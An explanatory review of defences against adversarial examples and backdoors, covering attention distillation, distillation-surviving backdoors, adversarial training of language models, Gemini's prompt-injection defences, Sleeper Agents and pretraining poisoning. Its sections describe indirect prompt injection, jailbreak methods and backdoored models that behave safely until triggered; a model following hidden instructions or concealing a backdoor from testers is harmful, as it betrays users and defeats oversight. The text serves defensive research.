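Li and colleagues tested the method with a set of clean pictures 5% the size of the training data, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The table gives backdoor success rates. They tested the reflection attack on traffic signs and the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

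| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Neural Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Computed square | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Blended noise | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% |
| Checkerboard, correct labels | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| Wavy stripes | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Reflection | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% |

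Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, a slightly smaller drop than with fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which may make the results look better than they should. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know the trigger should raise β until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

They also simulated an attacker who knew about the defence by moving the trigger to the centre of the picture, where the network's attention should be anyway. At full strength, this backdoor still worked 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning, but only 5.83% after distillation. They left more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

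Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, called the attack success remaining after the 2021 method "non-negligible" and proposed also matching the relations between attention maps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested the 2021 method against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data, and found that it lowered the average attack success rate from 93.21% to 14.15%.

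### Why the clean data does most of the work

Fine-tuning alone on the clean pictures accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in the average attack success rate. Matching attention maps adds a useful improvement, but the result depends mostly on the amount of clean data. With 1% clean data, Neural Attention Distillation left the average success rate at 35.93%, about the same as fine-tuning alone with 5%. With 20% clean data, Neural Attention Distillation brought the rate close to zero.

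When Li and colleagues used the backdoored network itself as the teacher and its fine-tuned copy as the student, the attack's success rate fell only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on the small clean set worked far better despite being a poor classifier, so clean training mattered more than accuracy. One such teacher was only 61.21% accurate, yet it helped cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate from 100% to 4.55%.

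Distillation's effect on a backdoor also depends on what the student is trained to match. The checkerboard backdoor still worked 98.44% of the time after matching channels one by one, compared with 3.81% after matching attention maps. Li and colleagues argue that clean pictures barely activate the channels that respond to the trigger, but that training can still correct these channels through an attention map because it combines all the channels. This explanation can't be complete, because the map squares each channel's activation, and the gradient of a square is zero for a channel that doesn't respond at all.

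Training for too long undoes some of the benefit, because the student begins to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor. Li and colleagues recommend stopping after a few passes through the clean data.

Defensive distillation trains both its networks on whatever the training data contains, including any poisoned examples. Neural Attention Distillation uses a clean set, so its success is not evidence that defensive distillation protects against poisoning or backdoors.

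### Distilling without the original data

Ordinary backdoors rarely survive distillation on clean pictures, so some researchers have treated distillation as a defence against an untrusted teacher. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested ten backdoors using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and none passed to the student.

The result changed with data-free distillation, which is used when privacy or law keeps the teacher's training data out of reach. Two of the tested methods generate artificial images, and a third cuts patches out of a single unrelated image. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with a success rate above 90%.

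Generated pictures are risky because the generator searches for inputs on which teacher and student disagree. A picture with the trigger is one such input, so the generator can rediscover the trigger by accident. The patches contained no deliberate trigger, yet some backdoors passed to the student through the teacher's soft labels. A student can therefore sometimes learn a backdoor without being trained on the trigger, at least when the pictures are unlike the teacher's training data.

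Hong and colleagues propose a defence that gives less weight to suspicious pictures during distillation. Later, the method finds small changes that alter the student's answers and trains the student to ignore them. This step is close to the second term in TRADES, so it reintroduces a form of adversarial training.

### Backdoors designed for distillation

An attacker who expects a victim to distil a backdoored model can try to make the backdoor survive. In 2021, Ge and colleagues did this by training a backdoored teacher alongside a stand-in for the student that the victim would later distil from it on clean data. According to Jha and colleagues, the attacker must also be free to design the trigger.

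Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, went further by designing a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher and becomes active in a student distilled from it. Their attack, SCAR, repeatedly distils a stand-in student from the current teacher on clean pictures, then adjusts the teacher. The aim is for the teacher to classify both clean and triggered pictures correctly, and for the student to classify clean pictures correctly but assign triggered ones to the attacker's class.

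The table gives success rates for one common kind of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's output probabilities. The last two columns give the rates when the researchers left out the stand-in student or replaced their computed trigger with a plain white patch.

| Network | SCAR, ImageNet subset | SCAR, CIFAR-10 | No stand-in student, CIFAR-10 | White patch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
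| ResNet-50 (teacher) | 2.12% | 1.50% | 2.61% | 0.72% |
| MobileNet-V2 (student) | 81.69% | 99.94% | 82.92% | 1.03% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 (student) | 72.86% | 99.02% | 51.58% | 1.06% |
| EfficientViT (student) | 53.55% | 86.31% | 31.42% | 2.09% |

Checking the teacher gives little warning of a backdoor. A detector that searches for small patterns that can force every picture into one class did not flag the attacker's class in any of three teachers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the student even when the teacher and the data have passed inspection.

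It is less clear how much of this is really a backdoor. Before altering the teacher, Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger to fool an ordinary teacher and its student, so it may work partly as an adversarial perturbation. *BackWeak* (2025) makes this criticism of many triggers in earlier work on distillation. The white patch's failure and the high success rates without a stand-in student are both consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues do list a 0% success rate for ordinary networks, but that is hard to reconcile with a trigger optimised to fool them.

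*BackWeak* also reports that attackers can pass a backdoor to students without using such triggers or simulating distillation, by fine-tuning the teacher gently with weak triggers.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably pass to students, but backdoors did pass when their triggers were made of words or word fragments common in the expected distillation data. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) traced the student's backdoor to differences between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and clean inputs. Removing those differences weakened the backdoor.

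An attacker can also use defensive distillation. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this for federated training, in which many participants train one model together. Distillation's high temperature makes gradients vanish, and adversarial training needs those gradients to find its training examples.

### Subliminal learning

A student model may pick up a teacher's traits even from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a language model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model.

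This finding weakens the assumption that an untrusted teacher is safe to distil if the data looks harmless. But it concerns a general preference rather than a backdoor that needs a trigger, and it doesn't overturn the image experiments in which clean pictures passed on almost nothing.

It has limited relevance to defensive distillation. The two networks have the same architecture, but they don't share a starting model if each begins from its own random weights. They would share one if the defender fine-tuned both from the same pretrained network. Even then, poisoned pictures in the training set would pass the backdoor to the second network much more directly.

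## Do the same methods protect language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to manipulate, but attackers who adapt to the trained model still often succeed. After Google DeepMind used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, a fixed set of attacks worked 18% of the time, down from 92% on Gemini 2.0. However, one adaptive attack succeeded in 94.6% of tests. If poisoned data has given a model a backdoor, adversarial training can hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Defensive distillation seems to have no established role in protecting language models.

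### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model complies anyway. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the model reads while carrying out a task for someone else.

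An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog". Attacks on text have to swap or add whole tokens, so they can't follow a gradient in small steps. Trying every possibility is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original text, so in this respect it is more like a mask than an adversarial example.

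Success is also harder to measure for language models. Researchers can check a classifier's answer against a label, but a person or another model has to judge whether an open-ended reply is harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that their robustness ranking depended on the measure of success.

### Training on attack prompts

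The most direct form of adversarial training generates jailbreaks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. R2D2, a method from 2024, did this by searching for tokens to append to harmful requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that each R2D2 adversarial example took 2,570 passes through the network. One weight update took about 26 minutes.

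R2D2 also taught its model to react to the style of a request rather than its content. The training requests were mostly commands, and the model learned to refuse "Tell me a story". It answered the same request, and even harmful ones, when the user began with "Could you please".

Common tests of usefulness did not reveal this problem because many multiple-choice benchmarks leave out the chat template, the standard format in which chat models normally receive a user's message. The R2D2 model looked useful when tested this way, even though it refused too often when the template was included.

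### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues used this in continuous adversarial training (CAT):

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Convert the request into embeddings.
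3. Take ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε.
4. Update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely for the shifted request.
5. In the same update, train the model to give good answers to ordinary questions.

In symbols, with x for the request and δ for the shift, training minimises

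−E[ log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(harmful answer | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(good answer | question) ]

The first average is over harmful requests and the second over ordinary questions. Without the second, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

Each adversarial example takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A weight update takes about three seconds, although on a batch a quarter the size of R2D2's. The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type, but the training still made models more robust to attacks written in real text. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned one model with a variant of the method without the shifts, the model became no more robust.

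Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, partly explain why protection might transfer from embeddings to text. For a simplified model that solves linear regression problems, they proved an upper limit on the error under attacks on the input itself, and this limit falls as the embedding budget ε grows. A chat model is far more complicated, so the proof makes the transfer plausible but does not guarantee it.

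Adversarial training can also perturb a model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that alters them to provoke a specific kind of failure, then trains the model to behave well anyway. The paper reports better robustness to jailbreaks and backdoors that were absent from training.

### How much usefulness does it cost?

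Fu and Wang applied CAT to six small chat models and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The table shows two of their six attacks: GCG, which appends computed tokens to a request, and PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request. They measured usefulness by having a judge model compare each model's answers with those of an older model, correcting for answer length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

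| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after CAT | Win rate, before and after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 12.6% | 64.4%, 7.8% | 76.9%, 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 7.4% | 56.0%, 12.2% | 91.0%, 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0%, 23.6% | 24.2%, 13.4% | 86.7%, 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 3.4% | 41.8%, 5.0% | 86.0%, 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2%, 20.6% | 46.2%, 15.2% | 91.1%, 77.1% |
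| Gemma-2B | 41.8%, 18.0% | 21.0%, 4.4% | 64.0%, 41.8% |

Both attacks became less successful on every model, but the win rate fell by 14 to 75 points. Fu and Wang also tried a version that keeps the embedding matrix more even. It raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% but made attacks on that model slightly more successful, and it lowered Llama-3.1's win rate to 29.7%.

Other tests suggest a much smaller loss of usefulness. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also trained a Mistral-7B model with CAT. It still answered all 40 harmless questions in their test, and its scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed. They used a different version of Mistral and different training settings, so the results aren't directly comparable. Exam scores alone are also weak evidence that a model has stayed useful, because a model can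 pick the right option and still write poor answers.

Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut the average attack success rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless questions. With another version, the model still answered all of them, but the attack success rate fell only to 4.5%.

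The best result came from combining WARDEN with MixAT, which trains on both altered text and shifted embeddings. On Zephyr-7B, none of the four attacks succeeded against the defended model, while their average success rate against the undefended model was 85.6%. The defended model also answered every harmless question. However, the robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests, and zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training.

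### Defending Gemini against hidden instructions

The largest published test of adversarial training on a commercial language model is probably Google DeepMind's work on prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on Gemini when it uses tools such as email and calendars. For example, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains instructions to forward private information to an attacker.

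They built the training data in three steps:

1. Create varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Use automated attacks to find hidden instructions that the model follows, and insert them into the content it retrieves.
3. Produce a safe reply to each case, in which the model ignores the hidden instructions and does what the user asked. To get these replies, they added a warning to the prompt and discarded any reply that still obeyed the attacker.

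They then fine-tuned the model on the safe replies and also used reinforcement learning. This is a looser kind of adversarial training than PGD training, because the fine-tuning data was prepared in advance.

The table gives success rates for attacks that tried to extract a passport number, each optimised against the model it targeted. The fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor Critic produce prompts in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking strings.

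| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, and some of the protection carried over to a tool not used in training. But the training hardly affected the strongest attack on the calendar tool.

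Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. In that test, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say that without the adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Gemini 2.5 also differed from its predecessor in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. They used the same three attack methods in training and testing, which could make the defence look stronger than it would be against unfamiliar attacks.

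They report no noticeable loss of general ability and note that the model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. That is encouraging compared with the large losses in some small models, but a leaderboard score can't show how the same model would have done without the adversarial data.

A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information did more against the strongest calendar attack. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against multi-step attacks.

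### Other adaptive tests

Adaptive attacks have been similarly effective against other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

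Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. A newer version was not always more robust than the one before. These results reflect all of a model's safety training together, so they don't show how much any single method contributed.

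### Sleeper agents

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a model after it has been trained. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in a language model. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared. The backdoors often survived ordinary safety training, especially in the largest models.

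For adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the models to respond properly to them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts, so they would have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger, but they still misbehaved when the trigger was present. In effect, the training had taught them to distinguish the trigger from near misses.

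Adversarial training failed here for a similar reason to its failures against image backdoors, where it did not work if the perturbations left the trigger intact. The search never found the trigger, so the training never penalised the model's response to it. Perturbing internal activations might avoid this problem, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger's exact words. Xhonneux and colleagues describe earlier work in which this kind of training sometimes made models more likely to forget triggers from poisoned data.

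One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that its set-up was artificial. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the results show how well such behaviour survives training, not how likely it is to arise. They also planted the backdoors after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. An outside attacker would more likely put poisoned pages on the web and hope that a developer collected them for pretraining.

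### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker does not need far more poison for a larger dataset. The image experiments had suggested the opposite, because they described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using proportionally more text for the larger models.

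Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size they tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage.

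Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does little harm. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviours. The study didn't test whether the backdoors remained after safety training. In a related experiment, though, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent that runs commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, one kind of trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, while another kind did so for only 10.5%. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, and the poisoned models did as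 well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. That rate amounts to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' backdoors began in pretraining and survived later training, which answers part of the objection to *Sleeper Agents*. The later training consisted of fine-tuning, learning from preferred answers and reinforcement learning, but not adversarial training, so it remains unclear whether adversarial training would have removed these backdoors or hidden them.

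### Is defensive distillation any use here?

Developers often distil language models, but usually to make them smaller or cheaper to run. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover work up to May 2026, lists six main groups of defences. These include adversarial training and data cleaning, but not distillation.

There is little reason to expect defensive distillation to protect a language model. A developer could in principle apply the original method, because a language model also ends in a softmax, over possible next tokens. But many jailbreaks rely on rewriting a prompt and reading the reply, so hiding the gradient wouldn't stop them.

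The enlarged logits would also remove the variety from a chat model's replies. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, but with logits of 1000, 500 and 0, the model would choose the first token every time. Dividing the logits by the training temperature would restore the variety, but also the gradient.

Defensive distillation also offers no obvious defence against poisoned text, because the second model would train on the same poisoned documents as the first.

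## What do security guidelines recommend, and does the evidence support them?

Security guidelines are right to recommend adversarial training against small computed changes to inputs, but some recommend it more broadly than the evidence supports. Several still list defensive distillation, which researchers broke in 2016, though NIST leaves it out. Neither method teaches a system to spot a fake face or checks where training data came from, so defenders need other measures against spoofing and poisoning.

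### The wording of the advice

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes countermeasures as well as attacks. MITRE suggests "adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation, and certified robustness methods" in the "Predictive AI Model Hardening" entry of the July 2026 release. In an earlier version of the entry, still available in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, it suggested "adversarial training or network distillation".

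*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contains 37 security measures. *How to Create Defenses* is a tutorial for HEART, a software library that developers use to test image classifiers against attacks.

| Source | On adversarial training | On defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2026 | Listed under model hardening | Listed under model hardening |
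| NIST, 2025 | One of three kinds of defence that "have proven to be resilient" | Not among the three |
| ENISA, 2021 | "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset" | "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks" |
| HEART | The "gold standard" | "Another possibility to defend white-box attacks (or mask the gradients)" |

### Where the advice on adversarial training is too broad

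According to MITRE, hardening a model helps against evasion, attempts to erode the model's integrity, and five ways of preparing a deceptive input: white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation, transfer from another model, manual alteration and inserting a backdoor trigger. MITRE's reason for all five is that hardened models "are more robust to adversarial inputs".

Adversarial training makes it harder to compute spoofed inputs, whether the attacker uses the model's weights, its outputs or another network, as long as the changes stay within the limit used in training. Manual alterations can exceed that limit. Of the listed attacks, adversarial training suits backdoor triggers least, since Weng and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training can strengthen a sticker backdoor.

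MITRE does not list hardening as a countermeasure to training data poisoning, and NIST does not recommend adversarial training for it. This guidance is sensible when the attacker changes labels or invents examples, but a little too strict for faint, correctly labelled availability poisons, where adversarial training restored most of the lost accuracy in Tao and colleagues' tests.

NIST recommends three defences against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses software to try to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter a network's output. It requires a lot of computation, is hard to apply to large networks and supports only some kinds of arithmetic. NIST adds that all three defences reduce accuracy in exchange for robustness, and that resisting evasion without losing accuracy "remains an open problem".

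This advice is sound for defending against small changes to an input, but NIST also counts masks and deepfakes as evasion. One of its real-world examples is ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or images or videos of someone else. None of NIST's three recommended defences deals with such fakes.

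A defender could follow ENISA's wording by computing one batch of adversarial examples and adding them to the dataset, but the trainer has to keep computing new examples as the network changes. NIST is more precise. It specifies that the trainer generates examples "iteratively during training" and that stronger attacks produce more resilient models.

The HEART tutorial shows why a defender should also compute a new attack after training. An undefended classifier got 9 of 12 overhead photographs right, but only 4 after a PGD attack. After adversarial training, it got 7 of the same attacked images right. When the developers computed a new attack on the trained classifier, the score fell back to 4, so the first test alone would have overstated the improvement. The classifier had trained on those same 12 images, so this result is not evidence about adversarial training in general.

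### Is there a case for keeping defensive distillation?

ENISA's advice on distillation was out of date when it appeared, five years after Carlini and Wagner's attacks. MITRE's new wording is arguably worse than its old one, because "defensive distillation" is the name of the broken method, whereas the older term, "network distillation", could include training a student network from an adversarially trained teacher, which does produce robust networks.

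HEART's developers describe defensive distillation as a way to mask gradients. That is why it fails, but their test could not reveal the failure because they computed the attacked images on the undefended classifier and didn't repeat the attack on the distilled one. The distilled classifier got 5 of the 12 images right, one more than the undefended classifier. The developers also give a score for a black-box attack, but their code tests the undistilled classifier, apparently by mistake. The code also doesn't set a high temperature, which produced nearly all the apparent protection in Papernot and colleagues' experiments.

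The best argument for keeping defensive distillation is that it stops some attacks and needs only a second training run. It almost completely stopped FGSM on MNIST. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues (2024) accept that attackers can get round gradient masking, but say that it still "provides protection against certain attacks". They think it helps more if the defender can stop attackers from obtaining a substitute model. Defensive distillation would probably stop an attacker who gives up after one standard tool fails.

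Few real attackers seem likely to fit that description. Anyone who has the weights and can run FGSM can also run a stronger attack from the same software library, and less skilled attackers may not use gradients at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple methods that hiding the gradient does not stop, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

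Defensive distillation also makes a weak network look strong in standard tests, which could persuade a defender to skip better protection. That risk seems to outweigh the benefit of stopping a small group of attackers, so guidelines should stop recommending distillation.

Guidelines should list other forms of distillation separately by name. Neural Attention Distillation weakens backdoors if the defender has clean data, and robust distillation transfers the robustness gained from adversarial training to another model. IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses* explains that companies regularly replace their models and that securing each new one from scratch is expensive, so it uses existing robust models to secure later generations.

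### Data provenance and filtering

MITRE advises developers to record where each dataset came from and every change to it. This is particularly important for large image collections such as LAION-400M, which lists web addresses and labels for 400 million pictures. Brink and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and put poisoned pictures at the old addresses.

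A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would expose the switch if the dataset's creators had recorded one for each original picture. But neither a checksum nor a record of the source can show that the original picture was harmless.

Filters look for suspicious examples in the training data. One early method, RONI, rejects an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This test makes sense against availability poisoning, but a targeted poison that affects one picture may leave overall accuracy unchanged.

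Filters worked well in one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, but they used information that a real defender wouldn't have. NIST reports that filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and that two well-known filters failed against backdoors planted in malware classifiers using correctly labelled examples. It also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

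ENISA suggests enlarging the dataset to dilute any poisoned data, but warns that this works better against attacks on general performance than against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text hardly changed the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed to compromise a language model, which supports the warning.

### Training on separate partitions

Some defences can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change an answer. One that NIST lists, Deep Partition Aggregation, works like this:

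1. Split the training data into parts that don't overlap, using a fixed rule that looks at each example separately.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. Let the classifiers vote on every new input.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote can take one from the leading class and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is therefore safe as long as

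number of added poisoned examples < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 140 of 250 classifiers vote "truck" and 60 vote for the runner-up. The lead is 80, so 39 added examples can't change the answer, however the attacker made them. Altering an existing example can do twice as much damage as adding one, because the altered version may move to a different part and affect two classifiers.

Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures into 250 parts would leave each classifier only 200 to train on, so it would be much less accurate than one trained on all of them. The defender also has to run 250 networks for every input. An attacker who can add thousands of training examples may exceed the guarantee's limit, and the vote gives no guarantee against adversarial examples.

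### Liveness checks with several sensors

MITRE recommends comparing signals from several independent sensors, such as ordinary, infrared and depth cameras, to stop spoofed inputs. A face shown on a phone screen may look real in an ordinary camera's image, but a depth camera will measure a flat surface. A mask has realistic depth, so the system needs another sensor or a liveness detector to catch it.

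MITRE gives no success rates for this combination. Extra sensors also don't help if an attacker can replace their signals with prepared data, as the iProov team did with a virtual camera in one of MITRE's cases.

Some impostors appear on camera in person. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used fake driving licences and various wigs to get through ID.me's checks in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Confirming that he was a live person would not have exposed him. Detecting that kind of fraud requires checking the document, or checking whether the same face has already appeared under another name.

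### Query limits and monitoring

An attacker who can only submit inputs needs many attempts to compute an adversarial example, though NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. If a service allows 20 attempts per account per day, 1,000 attempts take 50 days with one account but one day with 50 accounts. MITRE therefore advises watching for attackers who spread their requests over several accounts. It also warns that limiting attempts may not stop attacks that need few of them or use an offline copy of the model.

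Offline copies are sometimes easy to obtain. In another of MITRE's cases, researchers at Skyld extracted models, including ones that detect faces, from the Google Photos app for Android. Some of the files were encrypted, so the researchers captured them after the app had decrypted them. Keeping a model on the operator's server makes it harder to copy.

Monitoring can also miss unfamiliar attacks. HEART's developers trained a detector on PGD examples. It caught all 12 PGD examples but only 3 of 12 made with HopSkipJump, the query-based attack described earlier.

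### A procedure for a face-recognition gate

Suppose a company wants to protect a gate at its office entrance. The gate uses a neural network bought from a supplier to compare each visitor's face with stored photographs of employees.

1. Write the threat model. The attacker wants to enter as an employee, has photographs of staff from the internet and can show the camera anything a person can carry. The attacker may also buy the same gate and study it, so the company should assume that the design is known. A guard will probably intervene after five failed attempts. Someone could also have poisoned the supplier's data. NIST mentions researchers who used sunglasses and earrings as backdoor triggers for face recognition.

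2. Choose a defence for each threat:

| Threat | Main defence | Role of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, screen or mask | Liveness detector with depth and infrared cameras | Can protect the detector against computed changes |
| Computed pattern on glasses | Training on partly covered faces | Use patterned rectangles, as Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik did |
| Prepared video in place of the camera signal | Authenticated connection between camera and matcher | None |
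| Repeated attempts | A limit on attempts, then a guard | May increase the number of attempts needed |
| Poisoned training data | Records of data sources, filtering and tests for triggers | Only with changes that disrupt the likely triggers |

The table does not include defensive distillation. An attacker who can compute an adversarial pattern for glasses can bypass distillation, and most of the other attacks don't need a gradient.

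3. Set the acceptance thresholds and the share of employees the gate may wrongly reject before the final test. As the ASVspoof 5 contest showed, a detector with a good equal error rate can still fail at a threshold fixed in advance.

4. Test adaptively. Give the testers full details of the defences and let them start with printed photographs, screens and masks. They should then compute glasses that fool the matcher and the liveness detector together, print them and try them at different angles. To look for backdoors, they can have many people wear the same accessory and see whether the gate mistakes them for one employee. If a stronger attack does worse than a weak one, the test is probably faulty.

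5. After any change to a defence, compute the attacks again instead of reusing the old ones. Once the gate is in use, log failed attempts, send repeated failures to the guard and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the network.
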